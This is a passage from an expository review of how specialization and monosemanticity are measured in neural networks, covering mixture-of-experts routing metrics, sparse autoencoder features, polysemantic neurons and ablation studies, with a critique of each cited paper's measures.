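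The overlap in the last row is the Jaccard similarity, the paper's other main measure. For each pair of domains, Wang and colleagues listed the experts with the highest average weights in each domain, taking as many as the model uses per token. They divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.87 in all three models, so two domains typically shared more than seven of their top eight experts, or, in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, between five and six of their top six. This is good evidence that the models are not like layer Z.

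But the overlap doesn't distinguish layer X from layer Y, because it ignores every expert below the top few. Wang and colleagues' examples suggest something like layer Y. They describe a "standing committee" of a few experts that handle common words and the framing of questions, while technical terms go to many other experts depending on context. Some of those other experts could be specialists.

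It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond MMLU, since all nine domains consist of multiple-choice questions in English. If every prompt ended with the same text, such as "Answer:", the last token would be identical in every domain, and similar routing would not be surprising. Wang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages and again found small committees that received much of the routing weight.

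But the committee members mostly differed between the two datasets. In the 14 layers with published committees for both, only 8 of the 32 members from MMLU reappear with web text, and in six layers none do. An expert has to rank both highly and consistently to join a committee, so one that drops out could still be heavily used. Even so, which experts dominate seems to depend on the kind of text.

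### Comparing one domain with equal use

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, propose a set of specialization metrics and apply them to five models. They count how many tokens the router sends to each expert while the models answer questions from nine collections, covering subjects such as law, medicine and code. Their "routing specialization" metric is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of one collection's expert use from equal use of all experts. Their "domain isolation" metric is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one collection's expert use and that of each other collection.

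For law in the invented layers above, routing specialization is 0.78 nats in layer X, 0.98 in layer Y and 1.47 in layer Z. Layer X gets a substantial score even though none of its experts is used more for law than for medicine, because the metric also counts unequal workload across experts. Domain isolation, which measures only differences between domains, is 0 in layer X, 0.27 in layer Y and 1 in layer Z.

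Averaging the published scores over the nine collections gives:

| Model | Routing specialization | Domain isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Both metrics support the paper's conclusion that routing depends more on the domain in the Qwen models than in GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-R1. The second model, which has extra training in step-by-step reasoning, has higher routing specialization than the first but lower domain isolation in seven of the nine collections, meaning that its domains shared experts more. *DBES* presents the higher specialization as a sign that complex reasoning requires precise routing to specific experts. The lower isolation may be because a reasoning model writes many of the same phrases whatever the subject and sends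 them to the same heavily used experts.

Two of the paper's other metrics have more basic problems. "Normalized effective rank" is meant to measure how varied the combinations of experts are, but it treats expert 1 in every layer as the same column, although the numbering is arbitrary. Suppose two layers have two experts each and both send 70% of tokens to expert 1. The effective rank, before normalization, is 1. Swapping the two expert numbers in the second layer raises it to 1.69, although the model hasn't changed.

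The "routing stiffness score" multiplies the routing weights by random plus and minus signs and averages the results. A value near zero is supposed to show that routing is highly specialized, but random signs cancel out on average for any fixed router. In the paper's own check, the score halved each time the number of samples doubled, from 0.00004 at 500 samples to 0.00002 at 1,000 and 0.00001 at 2,000.

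### Hebrew and English

In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) score both columns and rows. They ran 1,300 pairs of matching Hebrew and English passages, at least 100,000 tokens per language, through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano. Both models have 128 experts per layer for the router to choose from.

For the columns, they calculated the entropy and Gini coefficient of each language's tokens across the experts in a layer. In Qwen3, the entropy in most layers was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, the same as if the tokens were spread evenly over 32 to 45 experts. In the last few layers, the entropy for Hebrew dropped well below that for English. After further training on a corpus that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English, Hebrew was spread over more experts than English in most layers, though some of the drop in the last few layers remained.

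These scores measure localization. They show that a few experts in the last layers processed much of the Hebrew text, but not whether those experts also processed English. Tokenization could also contribute to this concentration. If routing depends partly on token identity, a language represented with fewer distinct tokens will tend to use fewer experts. Bar Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that differences in tokenization may affect their results.

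For the rows, they use a "Language Specificity Index", the difference between an expert's average routing weights for Hebrew and English, divided by their sum. This is the class selectivity index for two classes, with a sign that shows which language has more weight. They call an expert specialized if the index is above 0.1 or below −0.1, so a "Hebrew-specialized" expert can have only a slight preference for Hebrew. At 0.1, an expert has 55% of its weight on Hebrew and 45% on English, and its Levins' B is 1.98 out of a possible 2.

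| Model | Hebrew-specialized | English-specialized | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3, after further training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron, after further training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

The table may overstate the loss of specialization in Nemotron, which looks almost total, because its counts come from averaging the index over all experts with the same number, one from each layer. Each model has 128 experts per layer and thousands in total. If expert 5 strongly prefers Hebrew in half the layers and English in the other half, its average is about zero and it counts as shared.

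A comparison within each layer avoids this problem. The cosine similarity between Hebrew and English expert use, averaged over Nemotron's layers, rose from 0.82 to 0.96. Bar Joseph and colleagues are therefore right that the two languages shared experts more after training, although the figure of 127 out of 128 is not a count of actual experts. They also associate the routing changes with better results on Hebrew tests, but the same training exposed the models to more Hebrew, which could have improved the results regardless of the routing.

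### Enrichment

A direct way to separate specialization from workload is to divide a domain's share of an expert by its share of the whole layer. A ratio above 1 indicates specialization. Economists call this ratio a location quotient and use it to find regions that specialize in an industry. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, call it enrichment and calculate it from the neurons inside each expert.

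They studied six models with nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Most subjects had one group of multiple-choice questions and one of free-form text. A neuron's importance for a group depends on its activations, the routing weight of its expert and the size of its output weights. For each group, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer, then kept those selected for that group alone. The enrichment of an expert for a group is

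(group's share of the expert's exclusive neurons) / (group's share of the layer's exclusive neurons)

Suppose medicine accounts for 10% of a layer's exclusive neurons. A heavily used expert has 200 exclusive neurons, 20 of them for medicine, so its enrichment for medicine is 1 (10% divided by 10%). A less used expert has 20 exclusive neurons, 10 of them for medicine, so its enrichment is 5 (50% divided by 10%). Medical neurons are overrepresented only in the second expert, although it has half as many of them as the first. No expert can have an enrichment above 1 for every group, so heavy use alone can't make an expert look specialized.

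Zhou and colleagues counted an expert as enriched for a group if the ratio was above 1 by a statistically significant margin. On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for any one group, depending on the model, and these experts contained 66% to 83% of that group's exclusive neurons. There were nine groups, so the average expert was enriched for between one and two of them.

They then checked the result on new documents. The enriched experts received a larger share of tokens from their own group than from the other groups, by 4 percentage points in the oldest Qwen model and 26 in Qwen3. Part of this association is built in, because a neuron's importance score includes its expert's routing weight and is summed over all the tokens the expert receives. An expert that receives many medical tokens is likely to have many important medical neurons. When Zhou and colleagues divided each neuron's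 score by the number of tokens its expert had received, the typical correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 across models to 0.16–0.38. It stayed positive in every model, so heavy use doesn't fully explain the pattern.

This result may be compatible with *The Illusion of Specialization*, which also tested versions of OLMoE and Qwen3, despite the apparent contradiction. An expert can be among the top eight for every domain and still receive more weight in one of them. The categories also differ, since Chinese text and computer code have less in common than two sets of exam questions in English.

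Even the format of the text affects which neurons are identified as important. When Zhou and colleagues compared two samples with the same subject and format, the sets of important neurons overlapped by 67% for multiple-choice questions and 61% for free-form text. The overlap was only 35% when the subject was the same but the format differed. Using multiple-choice questions for every domain therefore probably makes the domains look more alike. Experts could also specialize in something that occurs across domains, like the expert that closes LaTeX brackets in Herbst and colleagues' study.

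### Twenty-three scores for autoencoder features

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, build a table from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. Its rows are autoencoder features, its columns are the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and each cell shows how much the feature promotes that token as the next word. This avoids sampling error, but the tokens a feature promotes may differ from what activates it.

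Liu and Deng calculated 23 measures for every feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Some are concentration indices, such as the Gini coefficient and the entropy. Others measure whether a feature's top tokens resemble each other in spelling or meaning. Rank correlations showed that many were near-duplicates, so they kept three: the similarity in spelling of the top ten tokens, the similarity of those tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in the model), and the entropy of the top 100.

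The correlations between these three measures, ignoring signs, averaged between 0.53 and 0.69 across layers. Features that concentrate on a few tokens therefore tend to promote related ones, but there are many exceptions. One feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The similarity measures capture what these words have in common, but entropy and the other concentration indices do not. Entropy is therefore an unreliable way to judge whether a feature has a single meaning.

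The entropy also depends on how the cells are turned into shares. Because many cells are negative, Liu and Deng use *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each cell and divides each result by the total of the results. Adding a constant to every cell then no longer changes the shares, but multiplying every cell by a constant now does. Cells of 2 and 1 become shares of 73% and 27%, while cells of 20 and 10 become 99.995% and 0.005%. Liu and Deng first standardize the size of each feature's weights. Without this step, most of the entropies are close to the maximum.

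In this study, a feature counts as "semantic" if it passes thresholds on all three measures, each set at the median for layer 27. The average pass rate across the layers of Gemma-2-9B was 26%, but it rose to 51% with looser thresholds (the 25th percentile of strictness) and fell to 10% with stricter ones (the 75th). The ranking of the layers by pass rate was much more stable, correlating at 0.95 or higher with the original ranking under every alternative set of thresholds. The study therefore supports comparisons between layers better than it supports any particular percentage of semantic features.

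Liu and Deng also asked a language model whether each feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed closely with the labels, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the test left out the ambiguous features that had passed only one or two of the three thresholds.

### Autoencoders compared with their base models

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested whether autoencoder features are more nearly monosemantic than a model's own units by comparing how both respond to labelled concepts. Their table contains a whole distribution of activations in each cell instead of an average. The score for a unit is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distributions in its row:

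score = √(Jensen-Shannon divergence / log₂ k)

Here k is the number of concepts, and the divergence, in bits, compares all k distributions at once. The score is 0 if a unit responds the same way to every concept and 1 if none of the distributions overlap. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-2B and two autoencoders of different sizes.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia classes | Named entities |
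|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16,000 features | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65,000 features | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

The autoencoders scored higher on all five datasets, and the larger one scored highest. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that autoencoders reduce polysemanticity.

Their score has an advantage over the indices based on shares because it does not depend on the arbitrary zero point of a unit's activations and can handle negative activations. Adding a constant to the activations, or multiplying them by a constant, shifts or rescales all the distributions together and leaves their overlap unchanged.

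However, the score measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the concept, not whether the unit responds to only one concept. When the concepts are equally common, the divergence equals the mutual information between activation and concept. Suppose a unit's activation is always close to 10 for world news, 20 for sports, 30 for business and 40 for science. The activation identifies the topic, so the score is 1, although the unit responds to all four topics and has a Levins' B of 3.3.

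A unit that always has an activation near 10 for sports and does not activate for the other three topics is a perfect specialist, but the formula gives it only 0.64 because its responses to those three topics are identical. Fereidouni and colleagues override the formula and assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept.

This rule introduces the small-sample problem, since a feature that fires only once gets a perfect score. In the smaller autoencoder, 116 features are active at a time, so an average feature would fire about seven times in 1,000 tokens. In the larger one, with 93 active at a time, it would fire between one and two times. The base model's units activate at least slightly on nearly every token. If 30% of the smaller autoencoder's features got a score of 1 by chance and the rest scored no better than the base model's units, the average for parts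 of speech would be 0.54, the same as the reported result. The 30% is invented, but the example shows why the comparison needs a minimum number of firings per feature, or a null model with shuffled labels.

Fereidouni and colleagues also compared columns. For each concept, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated the proportion of all listed units that appeared on every list. For parts of speech, this was about 38% in the base model and 18% in the smaller autoencoder. This measure also depends on the zero point. One base-model unit they plot has activations of roughly 120 to 240 for all four news topics. A unit like this could appear on every list because its activations include a large constant, even if the variation around that constant had a single meaning.

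In this study, the base model's units are components of its *hidden state*, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They are not the gated neurons inside the layers, so the results don't show whether autoencoder features are more specialized than those neurons.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. As Liu and Deng summarize it, a language model represents more features than it has directions for, so the features have to overlap. A neuron that takes part in several features then responds to several unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

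In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes how common such neurons are. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers find that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neither claim is equivalent to a neuron's row having a Levins' B close to 1.

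Scoring a neuron's positive and negative activations separately makes it look more specialized if the two signs correspond to different categories. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 5 for French, −5 for recipes and 0 for everything else. Each sign covers one category and has a B of 1, but a score based on magnitudes gives the whole neuron a B of 2. Separate scores are reasonable, but this neuron still needs two labels to describe it fully, so 90% is not the proportion of neurons that a single label would describe.

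The word "main" matters as well. Suppose 80% of a neuron's positive response is to legal text and 1% is to each of 20 unrelated topics:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.80 |
| Levins' B | 1.6 |
| Exponential of entropy | 3.0 |
| Number of categories | 21 |

The label "legal text" would fit most of this neuron's activity. The neuron also responds to 20 other topics, so it is polysemantic under the strict definition. Both descriptions are correct, and they correspond to Hill numbers of different orders. The sample also matters, because looking only at the strongest activations can make legal text seem more dominant than it is.

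Anthropic's finding concerns concepts that a neuron contributes *at once*. A neuron could respond to French in half of its firings and to recipes in the other half. It would have a B of 2 and fit the usual definition of a polysemantic neuron, yet it would never contribute both concepts at once. This is reassuring for someone explaining a single output, because the context shows which meaning applies, but less helpful for someone monitoring the neuron across all inputs, since an activation could mean either thing.

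Zhou and colleagues found that only 28% to 40% of the most important neurons for a group of texts were exclusive to that group, so most were also important for at least one other group. This overlap does not necessarily mean that neurons mix concepts, because several of the groups had the same subject in a different format, and a neuron that responds only to question marks could be important for all the English groups. Their importance score also squares the activations, which combines positive and negative activations that Cammarata separates.

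To compare these views directly, researchers would need to score the same neurons on the same fine-grained categories, using firings sampled from the whole range of activation. If they also reported Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2 for each sign, and how often two unrelated concepts occur in the same activation, the results would show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

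## Interventions: whether a concentrated unit does a specialized job

*Defining and measuring ecological specialization* (Devictor, Clavel and colleagues, 2010) traces two senses of "specialization" in ecology to Grinnell and Elton. Grinnell's sense concerns what a species needs, such as food and habitat, and Elton's concerns its effects on its surroundings, such as which plants it pollinates. The same index, such as Shannon entropy, can summarize a range of needs or a range of effects. But Devictor and colleagues point out that most methods for Elton's sense measure at most a species' potential to have an effect, and rarely the effect itself.

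Most scores for neural networks describe what a unit responds to. A few use the tokens that a unit promotes, as Herbst and colleagues did for experts, which comes closer to describing its potential effect. To measure the effect itself, a researcher has to intervene, for example by switching the unit off and recording how much the error rises for each category. These increases form a second unit-by-category table, and the same indices apply to its rows. If the response table predicts the table of error increases, a unit's responses are a good guide to its job.

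Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on inputs where it was already zero, so removing a unit that fires only on French texts can affect only French texts. But a unit that responds to four topics may matter for only one of them, because other units can compensate for its removal on the rest.

### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether removing more selective units does more damage to a network. They set each unit's activity to zero, measured the rise in the network's error on test images, and correlated this rise with the unit's class selectivity index. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers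 showed no relationship. Selective units were also no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

Mutual information, an alternative to the selectivity index, was also a poor predictor of importance. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) report a similar result for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. The probes identified highly selective units as the most important, but removing those units caused only small deficits, and only in some cases.

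The breadth of a unit's effects also depends partly on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero, likely because the average makes a usually silent unit active on every input. Fixing a unit that fires only on French at its average could therefore change how the network handles code and recipes.

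### Average accuracy hides specialists

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit changed accuracy on each class. In one network, a version of AlexNet that sorts photos into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

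Averaging almost hides such losses. Even if removing a unit took one class from 100% accuracy to zero, the average over 365 classes would fall by only 0.27 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of the overall drop, but found that more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in their worst-affected class. In a network with hundreds of classes, a selective unit can therefore matter a great deal to one class while barely changing the average. Averaging explains the CIFAR-10 result less well, because with ten classes the same loss would lower the average by 10 points.

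The largest drop among many classes is also partly noise. Suppose removing a unit changes the outcome for 10% of the photos in every class, with gains and losses equally likely. The worst-affected class would typically lose about 7 percentage points in the places dataset, which has 200 test photos per class, and about 15 in ImageNet, which has 50. The losses for youth hostels and waterfalls are much too large to explain this way. Smaller losses should be checked on new photos, especially in ImageNet.

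Removing units one at a time can also miss a job that several units share. If two units both detect beds, the network may still recognize beds until both are removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after they removed five units from the last convolutional layer, and by more than 40 after they removed ten. Removing random units had almost no effect. The network evidently uses several units to recognize a class, so the damage from removing one understates its contribution.

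*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some for none. Units in the last group can still have a response profile, and therefore a concentration score, despite having no measurable effect on any class.

### The most selective class is seldom the most important

A unit can be narrow in both its responses and its effects and still have the wrong label. Suppose removing unit A, from the first section, raises the network's error as follows:

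| | French | Code | Law | Recipes | Levins' B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.92 |
| Rise in error (thousandths) | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.92 |

Levins' B is the same for both rows, but the unit responds mainly to French and matters mainly for code. This could happen if many other units handled French and few handled code.

In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, Martin (2021) compared each unit's selectivity for a class with how much removing the unit harmed performance on that class. The two were weakly associated, but a unit was rarely most important for the class it was most selective for. Labeling units by their top class would therefore often misidentify their jobs, however concentrated their responses are.

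Martin also found selective units in untrained networks. The networks had 200 hidden units, and their task was to recall lists of words. A unit counted as selective for a word if a gap of more than 0.1 separated its activations for that word from those for every other word. With one method of setting the initial weights, trained networks averaged 22 selective units at each step of a list. Untrained networks averaged 20, although they recalled almost no lists correctly.

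The comparison isn't exact, because the scores for trained networks cover only the words they recalled correctly. Martin also notes that other researchers have found more selective units after training. Still, the result shows that random weights can produce selectivity, and that an untrained copy of a network is a useful baseline. The untrained networks also had fewer word-selective units when there were more categories, with 35 to 42 per step for a vocabulary of 30 words but only two or three for 300 words.

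### Training networks to be more or less selective

Removing a unit shows how much a finished network relies on it, but the network might have learned to manage without selective units if training had discouraged them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimize:

loss = classification error − α × average class selectivity

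A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. The table shows what happened when they penalized selectivity:

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
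| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest setting tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify images well.

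However, these networks had few strongly specialized units to begin with. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so in a unit with an index of 0.35, the top class contributes only 1.03% of the summed class means, compared with 0.5% if all classes contributed equally. At an index of 0.22, it contributes 0.78%. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from weakening a preference that was already slight in a typical unit.

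Despite the penalty, a network might also preserve its class selectivity by spreading it over combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in the network as a whole, although selectivity changed little in the last two convolutional layers.

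They also checked the results with precision, the share of the images that activate a unit most strongly that belong to the most common class among them. For CIFAR-10 they used the top 1,000 images, which is the number of test images in each class. Penalizing the class selectivity index also lowered precision. Rewarding it raised precision in ResNet18, but the relationship became inconsistent in ResNet20 at high settings.

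A unit can have the highest possible class selectivity index but low precision. If a unit activates for only ten cat photos, its index is 1, because its average activation for every other class is zero. But its top 1,000 images consist of those ten photos and 990 on which it is inactive, and about a tenth of those 990 will be cats by chance. Its precision is therefore about 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.10. When Leavitt and Morcos strongly rewarded selectivity in ResNet20, they found more units that were inactive on most images. Training can thus raise the index without producing better detectors, so the index is a risky training target.

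Greater specialization does not always harm performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found that small artificial models could become more monosemantic without any increase in loss. Its categories were the individual features that made up the inputs, whereas Leavitt and Morcos used the classes the network had to predict. Beds appear in both bedrooms and youth hostels, so a good bed detector would have only moderate class selectivity. Discouraging class selectivity might therefore leave such a detector largely intact.

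### Ten neurons with perfect selectivity

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis at EPFL and Harvard Medical School, scored ten neurons from the image-and-text model CLIP in four ways. The *selectivity* score compares a neuron's activations on images of its concept with those on other images. *Causal impact* is how far the model's final representation of an image moves when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled. *Robustness* is how stable the activation is when noise or other changes distort an image. *Human consistency* is how often people recognize the concept in images that activate the neuron strongly, including synthetic ones. The table shows five of the ten neurons:

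| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 |
| Donald Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 |

Causal impact is on a compressed scale. On the original scale, changing the mushroom neuron moved the final representation by about 9% of its length, while changing the fashion-model neuron moved it by about 37%. Selectivity does not reflect this fourfold difference.

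That is partly because the selectivity score has a ceiling. It depends on the gap between the two average activations, measured in standard deviations, and it rounds to 1.000 for any gap above about 4.7. The Trump neuron's gap was 8.4. Bocini also chose neurons that were already known to be highly selective, so the thesis can't show whether less selective neurons have smaller effects.

The causal score measures only the size of an effect on images of the neuron's own concept. To find out whether the fashion-model neuron does a specialized job, one would also have to change it on images of other concepts, such as puppies and fire. If the representation changed just as much, the neuron's effect would be large but general.

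Bocini reports that the average of selectivity, causal impact and robustness predicts human consistency better than selectivity alone. The thesis's own table of scores doesn't support this, since the correlation between that average and human consistency is about −0.06 across the ten neurons. The scores support reporting the four measures separately, because a neuron can score high on one and low on another.

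### Changing the image instead of the unit

Some interventions leave the unit alone and change its input. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, used one to check a score for how clearly a neuron responds to several different things. They take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, sort them into two to five clusters, and multiply three components:

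- **Separation:** how far apart the clusters are, according to CLIP's representations of the patches.
- **Class alignment:** how well the clusters correspond to the image classes.
- **Distinctness:** how much better each cluster's best-matching text label fits than its second-best.

Each component is first compared with a null model and rescaled so that 0.5 means chance, so a neuron at chance on all three components scores 0.125. In ResNet-50, the index separated real neurons from the null almost perfectly in the last group of layers, where scores were also higher than in the group before it.

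The null model for separation is flawed because it rotates all the patches' representations together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The separation score depends only on those distances, so the rotated patches should get the same score as the real ones, apart from random variation in the clustering. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that this component alone perfectly distinguishes real neurons from the null in the last group of layers, a result that the null model they describe can't produce.

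The distinctness component doesn't compare the clusters with each other either. If a neuron responds to dogs in two poses, both clusters could match "dog" much better than any other label, and the neuron would get a high distinctness score despite having one meaning. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking, and distinctness scores from two versions of CLIP's text encoder correlated at about 0.21.

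Gupta and Kumar chose ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the image patch that most activated each one. A new patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's *other* cluster lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. This result fits poorly with the claim that the neuron responds to both clusters, because a patch from either one should activate it strongly. The new patch may have clashed with the rest of the image, or the neuron may respond much more strongly to one cluster than to the other.

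The patch swaps test what activates a neuron. They are better evidence about its responses than a list of top images, because the researcher controls what changes. But they don't test how the neuron affects the network's output, so they provide no direct evidence about its job.

### Language models

There is less direct evidence from language models, and the older results conflict. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Dalvi and colleagues found in 2019 that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. That same year, Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known neuron that tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, with equivocal effects on performance.

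A direct test would adapt Zhou and colleagues' experiment, using topics or languages instead of photo classes. The researcher would remove each unit, record the change in prediction error for each category, and compare the breadth of those changes with the breadth of the unit's responses. Prediction error is more sensitive than accuracy because it registers small changes in the probability of the right word.

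Text adds a complication because a unit can affect predictions many words after it fires. Suppose a unit fires only on the French introduction to a computer program and helps the model predict the variable names further down. The unit responds only to French, but removing it would worsen the model's predictions of code. Sorting individual tokens into categories, rather than whole documents, would reveal this difference.

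### Which meaning of "monosemantic" does an intervention test?

A concentration score could be evidence for several different claims. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies five criteria that researchers use to call a unit monosemantic. They are related, but a unit can pass one and fail another. The table lists them with the interventions that seem best suited to testing each:

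| Criterion | Does a concentration score help? | Suitable intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on a coherent set of inputs | Yes, with well-chosen categories | Change part of the input |
| Reliably detects a concept | Partly | Add the concept to inputs or take it away |
| Has a short description in words | Indirectly | Write new inputs from the description |
| Plays a single causal role | Only if computed from effects, and then imperfectly | Remove the unit or change its activation |
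| Can't be split into smaller components | No | Change parts of its activity separately |

A concentration score helps only partly with the second criterion because it doesn't account for the examples a unit misses. For instance, the Monarch butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined did not activate for 72 photos of Monarchs.

The paper argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide inconclusive evidence or describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. By this standard, a low Levins' B for a unit's responses is at best inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, even when measured accurately.

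The same caution applies when one such measure predicts another. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more stable units are also more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. But it defines monosemanticity as a consistent match between a unit's activation and a pattern of meaning, which is closest to the first two criteria. The correlation therefore doesn't show that stable units each play a single causal role.

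Removing a unit comes closer to testing its causal role, but counting the damaged categories isn't enough to show how many roles it has. Removing the bed unit lowered performance by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Levins' B for those two losses alone is 1.9, although the unit may represent a single variable, whether the photo contains a bed. A unit with two roles could also appear to have only one if other units took over the second role when the unit was removed.

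A more specific test is to replace the unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. If the bed unit represents only the presence of a bed, raising its activation on a photo of an empty room to the level it has for a bedroom should change the network's output the same way adding a bed to the photo would. Other changes would suggest that the unit has another role.

The last criterion calls for altering only some of a unit's activity. Gerstner and Schütze's "again" neuron is a good candidate for this test. Its positive activations fit that word when they come from two negative factors but show no obvious pattern when they come from two positive ones. A researcher could suppress each group of activations separately. If suppressing one group made the model worse at predicting "again" and suppressing the other affected something unrelated, treating the neuron as two units would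 explain it better than treating it as one.
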